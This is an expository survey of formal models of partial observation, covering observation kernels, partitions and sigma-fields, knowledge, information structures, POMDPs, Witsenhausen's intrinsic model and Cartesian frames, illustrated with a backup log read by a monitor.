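# Formal models of partial observation and what an AI system or its monitor can condition on

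## What it means to act on partial information

An agent with partial information has to choose its actions without seeing everything that bears on them. A card player cannot see the other hands, and a program that reads only a log file does not observe the disk directly. An AI system likewise acts on its inputs and memory. Formal models of partial observation specify exactly what such an agent can observe, and are used to derive which beliefs it can justify and which rules of behaviour it can follow. They apply equally to a monitor, an observer whose only action is a verdict on another system's behaviour. Decision theory, control theory, game theory and computer science each have their own version of these models and their own vocabulary, but the basic objects are few and the versions can mostly be translated into one another.

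### States, observations and policies

A world state describes everything relevant to the problem, whether or not anyone sees it. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. A state includes the robot's location, whether mail is waiting and how tidy the laboratory is, among other things. At each step the robot receives one observation from a finite list and then acts.

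If the state determines which observation the robot gets, an observation function assigns one observation to each state. If there is noise, an observation kernel gives the probability of each observation in each state. (An observation function is a kernel whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.) The robot's mail sensor has a kernel. In the mailroom, it shows "mail" with probability 0.92 when mail is waiting and 0.05 when there is none. Anywhere else in the building, it shows "no mail" whether or not mail is waiting. Boutilier and colleagues also let the probabilities depend on the previous state and the last action, which matters for actions taken to observe something.

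Observability ranges from full, where the agent observes the state itself, to none, where the agent receives the same observation every time and so learns nothing from it.

An agent can also act on what it remembers. Its history is the sequence of its observations and actions available to it at a given moment, and its policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to each history. Boutilier and colleagues score the agent on the sequence of states it brings about, but they define its policy on histories because the agent has no access to the states. With no observations at all, a deterministic policy is a fixed list of actions.

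Beliefs enter through Bayes' rule. A prior is a probability distribution over states before the observation, and a posterior is the distribution after it. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, write the posterior for a state s after an observation y as

P(s | y) = P(y | s) P(s) / Σ P(y | s′) P(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. Suppose, as an illustration, that the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that mail is waiting. In the mailroom, the reading "mail" raises this to 0.184/0.224, about 82%, and the reading "no mail" lowers it to 0.016/0.776, about 2%. In the hallway "no mail" leaves it at 20%, because there the sensor gives that reading in any case. The same two words support very different conclusions in the two places, and the difference comes entirely from the kernel.

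### A backup and its log

The following invented example, which later sections also use, is simpler than the robot. A program makes a nightly backup, checks it, and writes one line to a log. The backup can be sound, corrupt in a way the check detects, or corrupt in a way it misses. The program writes "error" if the check detects corruption and "done" otherwise. Whoever reads the log, a person or another program, sees only that line.

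| World state | Prior | Log line | Posterior after "done" | Posterior after "error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | done | 0.957 | 0 |
| Corrupt, noticed | 0.06 | error | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupt, unnoticed | 0.04 | done | 0.043 | 0 |

The probability of seeing "done" is 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94. Only 0.04 of that comes from a corrupt backup, so

P(corrupt | "done") = 0.04/0.94 ≈ 4.3%.

Before reading the log, the reader should have put the probability of corruption at 10%. The word "done" is therefore evidence that the backup is sound, but some chance of corruption remains, and rereading the log will not remove it.

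### What a policy must treat alike

An observation function sorts the states into groups called cells. Two states belong to the same cell if they give the same observation, so the observer cannot tell them apart. The cells form a partition, which means that they never overlap and together cover every state. Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology I*, represents a player's knowledge by the cell that contains the true state. The backup log has two cells. One contains only the noticed corruption, and the other contains the sound backup and the unnoticed corruption.

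The constraint on policies follows at once. A policy takes the log line as its input, and the same input gives the same output, so the policy must do the same thing throughout a cell. Suppose the reader can either keep the backup or run it again. There are 2³ = 8 ways to assign one of these actions to each of the three states, but only 2² = 4 ways to assign one to each log line. The log therefore allows four deterministic policies:

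- always keep the backup;
- always run it again;
- run it again after "error" and keep it after "done";
- run it again after "done" and keep it after "error".

The last rule is perverse, but the log allows it. The log rules out four others, including the one everybody would want, "run it again exactly when it is corrupt". That rule would have to distinguish between two states in the same cell.

Randomising does not get around this, because the probability of rerunning the backup after "done" has to be the same whether the backup is corrupt or sound. A reader who reruns it with probability one half does so for half of the unnoticed corruptions (2% of all nights) and half of the sound backups (45% of all nights). Whether such a policy is worthwhile depends on how much harm a lost backup does, which is a question about the value of the log and is discussed later.

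With a noisy sensor the cells are less obvious, since one state can produce several observations. Green and Stokey recover them by including the sensor's reading in the state. Each enlarged state pairs an original state s with a reading y and has probability P(s) P(y | s), and all pairs with the same reading form one cell. For the robot in the mailroom, with the prior of 0.2, the cell for "mail" contains the pair "mail waiting, reading correct" with probability 0.184 and the pair "no mail, false alarm" with probability 0.040. Dividing 0.184 by 0.2 gives back the kernel's 0.92, so the conversion works in both directions. The enlarged state includes whether the reading is correct, which the agent does not see. Green and Stokey consider the kernel the simpler description in general, but find partitions more convenient for comparing sources of information.

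### The same condition in terms of sigma-fields

Control theorists and probabilists usually state the constraint as a requirement that a decision be measurable with respect to the agent's information. "Information" here concerns which of several alternatives contains the true state. The notebook page *Information in Games and Decision-Making* contrasts this sense, used for decisions, with information theory's numerical quantity, which is measured in bits and concerns coding and forecasting. The usual formal object for the decision sense is a sigma-field, also called a sigma-algebra.

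A sigma-field is a collection of sets of states that contains the set of all states, the complement of each of its sets, and the union of any countable list of its sets. Each set corresponds to a yes-or-no question, "is the true state in this set?", and the sigma-field represents the questions that the observer can answer. Someone who can answer a question can also answer its negation, and someone who can answer several can say whether at least one of the answers is yes. The backup log yields a sigma-field of four sets: the empty set, the noticed corruption alone, the other two states together, and all three states. The log can't answer "Is the backup corrupt?" because the set of the two corrupt states is not in this sigma-field.

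A decision rule is measurable with respect to a sigma-field if, for every action, the set of states in which the rule picks that action belongs to the sigma-field. "Run it again exactly when it is corrupt" is not measurable, because the set of states in which it is corrupt is missing from the sigma-field. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, make measurability part of the definition of a strategy. They use a model that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen introduced in 1971, in which each agent has an information field that can cover other agents' decisions as well as the state of nature. For finite sets, they show that a rule is measurable if and only if it is constant on each atom, an atom being a smallest non-empty set in the field. The atoms form a partition, so in the finite case measurability is the same as the last section's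 requirement that a policy do the same thing throughout a cell. The follow-up, *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021), keeps this definition of a strategy but uses general sigma-fields, which are needed for continuous readings such as a temperature.

Modelling information with sigma-algebras can go wrong when there are infinitely many states. Dubra and Echenique (2004), in *Information is not about measurability*, give an example in which a decision maker modelled this way prefers less information to more. They trace the problem to how a signal is converted into a sigma-algebra, and a simple case shows how it can arise. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1. Sensor A shows the number exactly, while sensor B shows only whether it is at most one half, so A is the better sensor. A's cells are single points, but the sigma-algebra generated by single points contains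 only countable sets and sets whose complement is countable, and the lower half of the interval is neither. A bet on the lower half would then count as measurable for the owner of B but not for the owner of A, which is absurd because A's owner knows the exact number.

Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2013), in *Information and σ-algebras*, answer that a larger sigma-algebra does mean more information if a countable list of sets generates it, and that the same holds for other sigma-algebras once one removes a negligible set of states. *Formalization of Information* objects that their two conversions, from partitions to sigma-algebras and back, rest on different notions of information, one being belief and the other knowledge. For a sensor with real-valued readings, the practical remedy is to build the sigma-algebra from ranges of readings ("the reading is below 20 degrees") rather than from single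 cells. The problem does not arise with finitely many states.

### When an observer knows something

The partition also defines knowledge. An observer knows a fact if it holds in every state that the observer cannot distinguish from the actual one. Someone who reads "error" in the log knows that the backup is corrupt. After "done", the reader does not know whether the backup is sound, although 95.7% confidence that it is sound is justified. Whatever an observer knows is true, because the actual state is always one of the states in the cell.

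*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) applies this definition to networks of computers. Each agent has a local state, which is the information it may use to choose its actions, and it cannot distinguish two situations in which its local state is the same. Knowledge in this sense requires no inner life, and Moses ascribes it even to a light switch. In the OFF position, the switch "knows" that the lamp is dark. Whether it knows in the ON position that the lamp is shining depends on which situations the model includes. If the model includes a situation with a burnt-out bulb, the switch does not know that the lamp is shining.

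Because knowledge is defined relative to a model, a claim that a monitor knows something is only as reliable as the model's list of possible states. If the designer of the backup program forgets that the check can miss errors, the model leaves out the third state, and by the formal definition the reader of "done" now knows that the backup is sound, even though nothing about the disk has changed.

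The definition is useful because of its link to action, which Moses calls the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If an agent takes an action only when some fact holds, then it takes that action only when it knows the fact. Suppose it acted without knowing the fact. Then the fact would be false in some possible situation that looks the same to the agent, and the agent would act there too, contradicting the premise. This argument assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it acts, which *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) ensures by assuming deterministic protocols. In one of Moses's examples, a cash machine may pay out only to customers with good credit, so when it loses its connection to the bank, it must refuse even a customer whose credit is excellent.

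In the backup example, suppose the rule is "delete the old copy only if the new one is sound". A reader of the log never knows that the new copy is sound, so the only way to keep the rule is never to delete the old one. Deleting at random doesn't help, because any chance of deleting after "done" includes a chance of deleting when the new copy has corruption that isn't recorded in the log. The designer has to improve the log or relax the rule. A relaxed rule could be "delete only if the probability of corruption is below 5%". This is a rule about belief, and "done" satisfies it because the probability of corruption is then 4.3%.

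### What arrives, what follows from it, and what an action can depend on

What an observer receives, what it can infer from that, and what its action can depend on are three different things that are easy to confuse.

What a computer can infer from a message depends on the rule the sender follows. In another of Moses's examples, four computers stand in a line, each with a number, and the first must print the largest of the four and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and its neighbour sends it the number 100. If each computer passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first computer can conclude that the maximum is 100. If the neighbour merely reported its own number, the first computer cannot conclude this, since the third might hold 150. A computer can also draw conclusions from not receiving a message. In a version with clocks, where each computer forwards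 only numbers larger than any it has sent before, the first computer can conclude at time 3 that 100 is the maximum because nothing further has arrived.

Inference still can't distinguish states in the same cell, because a posterior is calculated from the history and so has the same value in all of them. A policy that acts on the posterior can therefore separate no more states than one that acts on the history directly. A better analyst might find that the figure of 4.3% should have been 6%, but no analyst can tell tonight's bad backup from last night's good one by the word "done" alone.

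An agent also doesn't necessarily use the information that reaches it. The definition of knowledge ignores how hard the knowledge is to compute, so Moses separates the designer's job of getting the required information to the agent from the job of making sure the agent detects that it has it. Suppose the log also recorded checksums (short fingerprints) of the original files and of the copy. If the two checksums differed, they would reveal a corruption that the program had missed. But a script that searches the log only for the word "error" would still treat that night like any other. To find out what such a script can act on, we have to look at what it reads, because the contents of the file set only an upper limit.

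The phrase "condition on" has different meanings for beliefs and choices. Conditioning a belief on an event means updating on it, as in the calculation of 4.3%. Conditioning a choice on a fact means letting the choice vary with that fact. Under the policy "run it again after 'error'", the reader conditions its choice on the log line. It repeats 60% of corrupt backups (0.06 out of 0.10) and no sound ones, and keeps the other 40% of corrupt backups because their logs don't show "error". An auditor who later learned the true state of every backup would find a strong correlation between corruption and repetition, and might wrongly conclude that the reader conditions its choice on corruption.

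## Writing down who sees what, and when

The reader of the backup log looks once and acts once. Most problems involve several decisions, often by several parties, and what one party sees can depend on what another did earlier. The information structure of such a problem specifies who observes what, when, and how that depends on the state and on earlier actions. Writing it down is mostly bookkeeping, but a mistake changes the problem, because the information structure determines which policies are possible.

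### A specification, one variable at a time

Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, use a format that also works as a checklist. They order the variables by time and divide them into system variables, which the world sets, and action variables, which somebody chooses. Each variable has a list of inputs, the earlier variables that directly determine its distribution. A system variable's inputs are its causes, while an action's inputs are what the decision maker sees or remembers at that moment, and the policy can depend on nothing else.

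To fill in such a specification, a modeller has to

- list the decision points and the actions available at each;
- list the other variables that matter, including every observation;
- write down what each party observes at each decision point;
- add what it still remembers, including its own earlier actions;
- note, for every observation, which earlier actions can change it.

Suppose the reader of the backup log can try to restore a file from the new copy before deciding whether to delete the old one. An auditor later judges whether the reader was careful, but sees only the log line and whether the old copy is gone.

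| Variable | Set by | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| s: condition of the new copy | nature | none |
| l: log line | backup program | s |
| a: test the copy or skip the test | reader | l |
| r: "restored", "failed" or blank | the test | s, a |
| d: delete the old copy or keep it | reader | l, a, r |
| v: "careful" or "careless" | auditor | l, d |

The reader's first action is an input of r, because without a test there is no result. It is also an input of d, because the reader remembers it, and a decision's inputs include only what something has stored. If the reader were a script that restarted between its two decisions and opened only the file with the test result, d would have the single input r.

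In the auditor's row, two log lines and two decisions make four possible inputs, so the auditor has 2⁴ = 16 deterministic rules. The rule "careless if the reader deleted the old copy without a test" is not among them, because a tested and an untested deletion can give the auditor the same inputs. If the reader deletes only after a successful test, the auditor can still treat every deletion as evidence of one. But that conclusion depends on the reader's policy, and a careless reader's deletions look the same.

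A modeler can represent simultaneous events by giving them consecutive places in the order and leaving each off the others' input lists. Random devices also need a row. A coin that two agents both see goes on both input lists and lets them coordinate, which two private coins would not. Altabaa and Yang also mark separately which variables the learning algorithm can see. These must include every system variable that any decision maker sees, and may include others. For instance, a training process could record the results of full restorations that the reader never gets.

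Drawing an arrow from each input to its variable turns the table into a directed graph. The arrows into decisions are information links, and the other arrows represent influence. The graph has no loops because inputs always come before their variables. It suits problems in which the order of events is fixed and the main question is what depends on what, but it is less convenient when earlier events determine who acts next. A later section uses such graphs to test which observations can be useful for a decision.

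### Game trees and perfect recall

A game tree handles a variable order easily. Each node stands for everything that has happened so far, including chance events, and each branch for a possible next move. An information set is a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, and it constrains strategies just as a cell does. (Altabaa and Yang use the same term for their lists of inputs.) In the backup example, the nodes "sound, done" and "corrupt but unnoticed, done" belong to one information set of the reader. The player must also have the same actions available at every node in the set, since otherwise it could use them to tell the nodes apart.

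Trees work well for small problems that one wants to follow move by move, but they grow quickly. If two players choose at the same time, the modeller has to put one player's move first and hide it from the other.

A player has perfect recall if it never forgets anything it knew or did. In a tree, this means that the same sequence of the player's own information sets and actions precedes every node in a given information set of that player. Perfect recall matters when a player randomises. The player can draw a complete plan at random before the game and follow it (a mixed strategy), or randomise separately at each decision (a behavioural strategy). Kuhn's theorem, which Heymann and colleagues prove for a more general kind of model, implies that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising separately. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* adds the converse, that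 the equivalence of the two methods requires perfect recall.

A program that forgets its earlier choices can have trouble coordinating later ones with them. In an invented example, a program picks server A or server B at one o'clock and again at two, but by two it has forgotten its first pick. If it chooses at random beforehand between the plans "A both times" and "B both times", the picks always match, and each is unpredictable on its own. If it instead tosses a fresh coin at each decision, the picks match only half the time. A program that remembered its first pick could repeat it at two.

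### Models with a state that evolves

When a process runs for many steps, a tree repeats the same structure over and over. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes one step and reuses it. It has a hidden state s, observations o, actions a and a reward to maximise, and the inputs at time t are

- for the state sₜ: the previous state sₜ₋₁ and the previous action aₜ₋₁;
- for the observation oₜ: the state sₜ;
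- for the action aₜ: the observations o₁, …, oₜ and the actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁.

(Altabaa and Yang print the actions up to aₜ in the last line, evidently a slip, since by their definition an action cannot be one of its own inputs.) The office robot in the previous section is a POMDP agent. The crucial assumption of a POMDP is that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Altabaa and Yang consider this often unrealistic, because a system may have no such state and its observations may depend on the past in more complicated ways. Adding the past to the state always makes the assumption hold, but the state may then become enormous.

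A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents with a common reward. The next state depends on all their actions, but each agent receives its own observations and acts only on its own history. No agent sees the combined record, so the team cannot use a policy that requires it. In Altabaa and Yang's version, an agent acts on its observations up to the previous step, whereas their POMDP agent also has the current one. Either convention is fine, but the modeller has to choose, and a one-step delay can matter a great deal to a monitor meant to stop an action. If the agents have separate rewards, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game.

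*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) refines this last model. In its factored-observation stochastic games, each player whose turn it is chooses an action, the world moves at random to a new state, and every player then receives an observation in two labelled parts, one private and one public. The observation can depend on the old state, the actions and the new state. Each player can recover the sequence of public observations from their own history, so every player knows that all the others can condition their choices on it.

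The label "public" describes how information arrived. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish it from common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Working out what is common knowledge can be hard. In their example, a friend would happily collect you from the airport and knows that you would like that, but unless the two of you have talked about it, you are probably better off taking a taxi. A card placed face up on a table is public, so its value is immediately common knowledge. Every player can then rule out all situations that conflict with the card, which lets an algorithm break a large game into smaller pieces. Poker programs rely on this. Factored observations therefore suit problems with several parties in which it matters who knows that others have seen something.

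In these games a player doesn't automatically observe its reward. Kovařík and colleagues mention a thief who has not yet looked inside the stolen wallet, and a robot that acts on a person's preferences without being sure what they are. Anyone who wants the agent to react to its reward has to include the reward in an observation.

### When each agent sees the other's choice

Hans Witsenhausen's intrinsic model starts with information and then adds an order of events, the reverse of all the models so far. Each agent in the model decides exactly once, so a person who decides five times counts as five agents. An agent's information field, a concept from the previous section, can contain questions about the state of nature and about any other agent's decision.

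The order then has to be derived from the fields. Heymann and colleagues give the example of a leader and a follower. The follower's field may include questions about the leader's decision, but the leader's field includes none about the follower's, so only the leader can go first, even though the description doesn't mention time. They also use fields to express two standard supervision problems. With a hidden type, the supervisor may see what the other party does but not its private information. With a hidden action, the supervisor may see the circumstances but not what the other party did.

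A modeller can write down fields that are circular. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1, and each sees the other's choice. Each has four strategies: always 0, always 1, copy the other, or do the opposite. An outcome is a pair of choices (u₁, u₂) that agrees with both strategies. If agent 1 copies and agent 2 does the opposite, then u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = 1 − u₁, so u₁ = 1 − u₁, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If both copy, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both outcomes, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. The number of outcomes for each pair of strategies is as follows.

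| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A model is solvable if every combination of strategies, in every state of nature, has exactly one outcome. This model is not solvable, although 12 of its 16 combinations do have exactly one outcome, so a modeller who tried only a few strategies might well miss the problem. Without solvability, the expected result of a policy is not well defined, because the policy may have no outcome or several.

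Witsenhausen proved that causality, a condition on the fields, guarantees solvability. A model is causal if its agents can be ordered so that what each of them knows depends only on nature and on the decisions of those before it. The order may vary with what happens, as long as the agents already in it determine who comes next. A causal model is solvable because the decisions can be computed one after another. In the circular example, neither agent can go first because each needs the other's decision.

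Solvability does not imply causality. Witsenhausen gave a counterexample, and the following three-agent model is another. Each agent again chooses 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees only whether agent 2 chose 1 while agent 3 chose 0. Agent 2 sees only whether agent 3 chose 1 while agent 1 chose 0, and agent 3 sees only whether agent 1 chose 1 while agent 2 chose 0. Each of the 64 combinations of strategies has exactly one outcome. For example, if each agent chooses 1 exactly when the condition it observes is true, the only consistent outcome is that all three choose 0. But no agent can go first, because what each one sees depends on the other two agents' choices, so no sequence of real events could carry out the model step by step. Causality is therefore the safer property to check for a system that somebody has to build.

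If two real programs read each other's output, the usual fix is to include time steps in the model, so that each program reacts to the other's output from the previous step. The copier and the contrarian then cycle from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). Two copiers keep their values if they start equal and swap them forever if they don't. In both cases the starting values determine what happens, so they belong in the specification.

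### Classical, partially nested and non-classical structures

Even when the order of decisions is clear, it matters how much later decision makers know about what earlier ones knew. Control theorists distinguish three kinds of information structure. In a classical structure, every decision maker knows everything that the earlier ones knew, as a single agent with perfect recall does. In a partially nested structure, a decision maker has to know what an earlier one knew only if the earlier one's decision can affect what the later one observes. All other structures are non-classical.

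The backup example is non-classical because the reader's decision about the old copy affects what the auditor sees, and the reader based that decision on a test result the auditor never gets. Giving the auditor a and r as well would make the structure classical. If the auditor saw only the log line, the structure would be partially nested, since no decision of the reader would then change what the auditor observes.

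In a non-classical structure, an action can also work as a message. Deleting the old copy frees disk space, but it also changes what the auditor can conclude about the test. The best time to delete may then depend partly on what the auditor will infer from the deletion, and the two policies have to be designed together. In a partially nested structure, this reason for signalling disappears because whoever sees the effect of an action already knows what the actor knew. Altabaa and Yang cite control research from the 1970s and 1980s that found that the information structure can determine whether finding the best policies for a decentralised system is tractable.

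### From the graph to a condition for learning

Altabaa and Yang ask how much data a learner needs if it doesn't know the probabilities in the model. For each point in time, they define a table with a row for every possible past the learner could observe and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of the observations in that past and future if someone takes the actions in them. The table's rank, the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others, measures how complicated the observable behaviour is. If the rank is small, a few numbers summarise everything the past implies about the future.

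The graph gives a bound on the rank before anyone knows the probabilities:

1. Draw the graph of all variables and delete every arrow that points into an action.
2. At a given time, find the smallest set of past variables, observed or hidden, that separates past observations from future ones. This means that once those variables are known, the past observations add nothing to a prediction of the future ones. (The graphical test for this is called d-separation.)
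3. Count the combinations of values these variables can take. The rank at that time is at most this number.

The separating set is called the "information-structural state". In a POMDP or a Dec-POMDP, it is the ordinary hidden state. If each observation depends only on the last m observations and actions, this state consists of those m observations and actions. If every observation depends directly on the whole past, this state is the whole past, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

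Suppose the backup program re-examines the same copy every night and its log lines are now noisy. After ten nights there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible logs, but the rank is at most three, because the copy's condition has only three values and past and future lines are independent given that condition. The reduction can be much larger with many agents. If ten agents each have two local states and two actions, and the next local state depends only on how many agents are in each state and how many take each action, Altabaa and Yang's bound is 484, compared with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 for a model that tracks every agent individually.

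Because step 1 deletes the arrows, the bound does not depend on what the decision makers see, as long as the learner records the same variables. Restricting an agent's inputs shrinks its set of policies, but it does not make the system's behaviour any easier to learn.

For efficient learning, the observations must also reveal something about the information-structural state, because a low rank alone is not enough. Altabaa and Yang call their condition for this "weakly revealing". It uses a matrix with one column for each value of the state. Each column lists the probabilities of all observation sequences over the next m steps, given each possible sequence of actions, and the columns must be linearly independent. The robust version requires the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least α, so that small errors in the estimates are not greatly amplified.

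The original, noise-free backup log fails this requirement. A sound copy and a copy with unnoticed corruption both always produce "done", so two of the three columns are identical. Adding the restoration test can fix this because it gives different results for the two copies. It is enough that some sequence of actions within the m steps would be informative.

Under the robust condition, Altabaa and Yang give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of trial runs it uses is polynomial in the size of the information-structural state, the number of steps, 1/α and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss. The size of the state enters this polynomial to the seventh power. The algorithm also assumes that some other procedure can solve the planning problem in the estimated model, which can be very hard. The section on beliefs discusses this further.

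Altabaa and Yang write that learning is intractable when the information-structural state is large, but their theorems give only upper bounds on how hard learning is. A large separating set suggests difficulty but doesn't prove it, because the actual rank may be far below the bound. Failing the revealing condition doesn't prove difficulty either. In the log example, one could merge the two conditions that always look alike and still predict every log line perfectly. The merged model would be useless for checking whether the copy is sound, but Altabaa and Yang's model doesn't cover that concern, because its reward depends only on variables the learner can observe.

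### Errors and their symptoms

A wrong information structure yields a valid solution to a different problem, usually without an error message, so the modeller has to recognise the mistake by its effects.

**Omitted own actions.** Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism* (an EFG, or extensive-form game, is a game on a tree), stress that an agent's observation history must contain its own decisions as well as what it received. For example, the mail robot may know where it is only because it remembers where it decided to go. After the reading "no mail", the probability of waiting mail is about 2% in the mailroom and 20% in the hallway. If the record contains only the reading, and the robot goes to each place half the time, the calculated probability is about 12%, which is wrong for both. A typical sign of this error is that the belief changes when the policy changes, even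 though the recorded observations are the same. The error stays hidden under a known deterministic policy, because the robot can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, but appears when the robot starts to explore at random.

A model can accidentally give a player information through the number of steps. In the games of Kovařík and colleagues, every player gets an observation at every transition, even if it is blank, so every player can count the steps. Suppose a backup program's log says "done" whether or not the backup was corrupted, but the modeller includes the program's internal retries, so nights with unnoticed corruption take five steps and sound nights take three. A reader who receives a blank at each step can then rerun exactly the corrupted backups. If the reader really opens the log only in the morning, this policy is an artefact of the model. Signs of this error are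 a solution that performs better than the listed observations should allow, or one that treats two histories differently when they differ only in their number of blanks. If the reader does watch the program run, the duration is real information and belongs in the specification.

The simplest remedy is to pad the shorter branches with dummy steps. Kovařík and colleagues use such steps to make time run evenly in game trees, and show that the tree grows at most quadratically. They decided against letting some transitions pass without any observation as the default, because an information set could then contain both a node and a later node on the same path. A game could even become non-timeable, meaning that no assignment of times to the nodes respects the order of moves and also gives all nodes in an information set the same time.

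An agent may or may not be able to tell where one observation ends and the next begins. In chess, for example, an opponent may move a pawn and press the clock thirty seconds later. Kovarik and Lisy define one version in which a player can distinguish this sequence from a move and a press that arrive together, and another in which the player may not be able to. They find that the two versions are not equivalent in general. Anyone modeling a monitor faces the same choice, because the log it reads may or may not have separate timestamps.

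**Observations undefined on another player's turn.** Traditional information sets cover only the nodes at which the player moves, so they specify what the player knows when acting but not when the player learned it. Kovarik and Lisy point out that, taken literally, this means players wait outside the room until their turn, hear the history from a referee, move and leave again. Giving the player the observation "Not your turn" at all other nodes only makes explicit that the information is missing.

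The problem appears when someone tries to recover what was public from the traditional information sets alone. Kovařík and colleagues give two games that differ in what the waiting player knows but become identical when only those sets are kept, so no method can tell which game the sets came from. They also apply an existing reconstruction method to a hand of limit Texas hold 'em. Along a path where one would expect 12 public states, it produces five, and these do not match the rounds of betting.

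This error is especially likely when modelling a monitor. If the monitor's only move is a verdict at the end, a traditional tree gives it information sets only there. That is enough to judge whether the verdict can be right, but not to judge how early the monitor could have reached it. To find out whether an alarm could have come in time, the modeller has to specify the monitor's observations at every step, including those at which it does nothing.

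## Testing what an agent can condition its choices on without assuming sensors

The models so far start from what each party sees, expressed as a kernel, a list of inputs or an information field, and derive the possible policies from that. One can instead start from the policies and work out what information they use. This helps when the agent has no obvious sensor, as with a company, or when the boundary between the agent and its surroundings is unclear. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed such a theory in 2020, in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He objects that the usual models assume a simple, stable relation between an agent's inputs and outputs and fix one way of dividing the world into variables.

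### Four definitions on a matrix

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of possible agents, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives a possible world a · e for every a in A and e in E. A possible agent, or "option" for short, is one complete way the agent could choose to be, such as a whole policy. A possible world is a whole course of events, including what the agent does.

If there are finitely many options and environments, the frame is a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each entry. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents it to philosophers as a generalised decision matrix. The theory of frames describes only which rows exist and what they make possible, whereas decision theory is normally used to find the best row. Two rows with identical entries count as the same option in the theory of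 frames.

The standard example comes from Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020). An agent either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, and, independently, it either rains or is sunny.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (u) | ur | us |
| No umbrella (n) | nr | ns |

A fact is a set S of possible worlds, namely those in which it holds. "It rains" is the set {ur, nr}. The agent can

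- ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S;
- prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S;
- control S if it can both ensure and prevent it;
- observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that gives the same world as a₀ in every environment where a leads into S, and the same world as a₁ in every environment where a leads outside S.

The option a in the last definition carries out the policy "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁". The policy's condition is that S holds in the world that a itself brings about, which becomes important when the agent can influence S. The definition includes no sensor or signal.

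### Checking the umbrella example

In the matrix above, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because row u lies inside {ur, us} and row n lies outside it. To test whether the agent can observe rain, take a₀ = u and a₁ = n. Some row must then lead to ur in the rain and ns in the sun. Row u fails because its outcome in the sun is us, and row n fails because its outcome in the rain is nr. These are the only rows, so the agent cannot observe rain. The only facts it can observe are the one that always holds and the one that never holds.

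Now suppose that the agent knows the weather before it leaves the house. This gives it two more options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (u) | ur | us |
| No umbrella (n) | nr | ns |
| Umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r) | ur | ns |
| Umbrella exactly when it is sunny (u↔s) | nr | us |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose a₀ and a₁. For each of them, the required row takes its rain entry from a₀ and its sun entry from a₁:

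| If it rains, act like ↓ / otherwise like → | u | n | u↔r | u↔s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
| n | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |
| u↔r | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
| u↔s | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |

Every entry is one of the agent's four options, so rain is observable.

The agent needs both new options, u↔r and u↔s. With only u, n and u↔r, it could sensibly carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, but rain would not be observable because the agent would lack the policy "if it rains, act like n, otherwise like u". Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in the Alignment Newsletter, calls the criterion "very black-or-white" because a single missing policy is enough to fail it. The backup reader's perverse policy of rerunning the backup only after "done" has the same role as u↔s. Nobody wants to follow it, but the choice counts as free to vary with the fact only if that policy is available.

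### Why nothing is both observable and controllable

Garrabrant gives a quick test that rules out many facts as observable. If S is observable, every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S holds.

To prove this, suppose that in some column e, the world in row a₀ is outside S and the world in row a₁ is inside S. If S were observable, the agent would have an option a for "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁". If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option exists. In the umbrella example, the option would be "if I have an umbrella, leave it at home, otherwise carry one", which no agent could carry out however well informed it was.

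No fact is both observable and controllable, provided there is at least one possible environment. An agent that controls a fact S has one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Every column then contains a world of each kind, so S fails the column test. (With no environments, the matrix has no entries, so every fact passes every test because there can be no counterexample.) If an agent can ensure an observable fact S, then S holds whatever the agent does. One row lies entirely inside S, so each column has an entry in S, and by the column test each column lies entirely in S.

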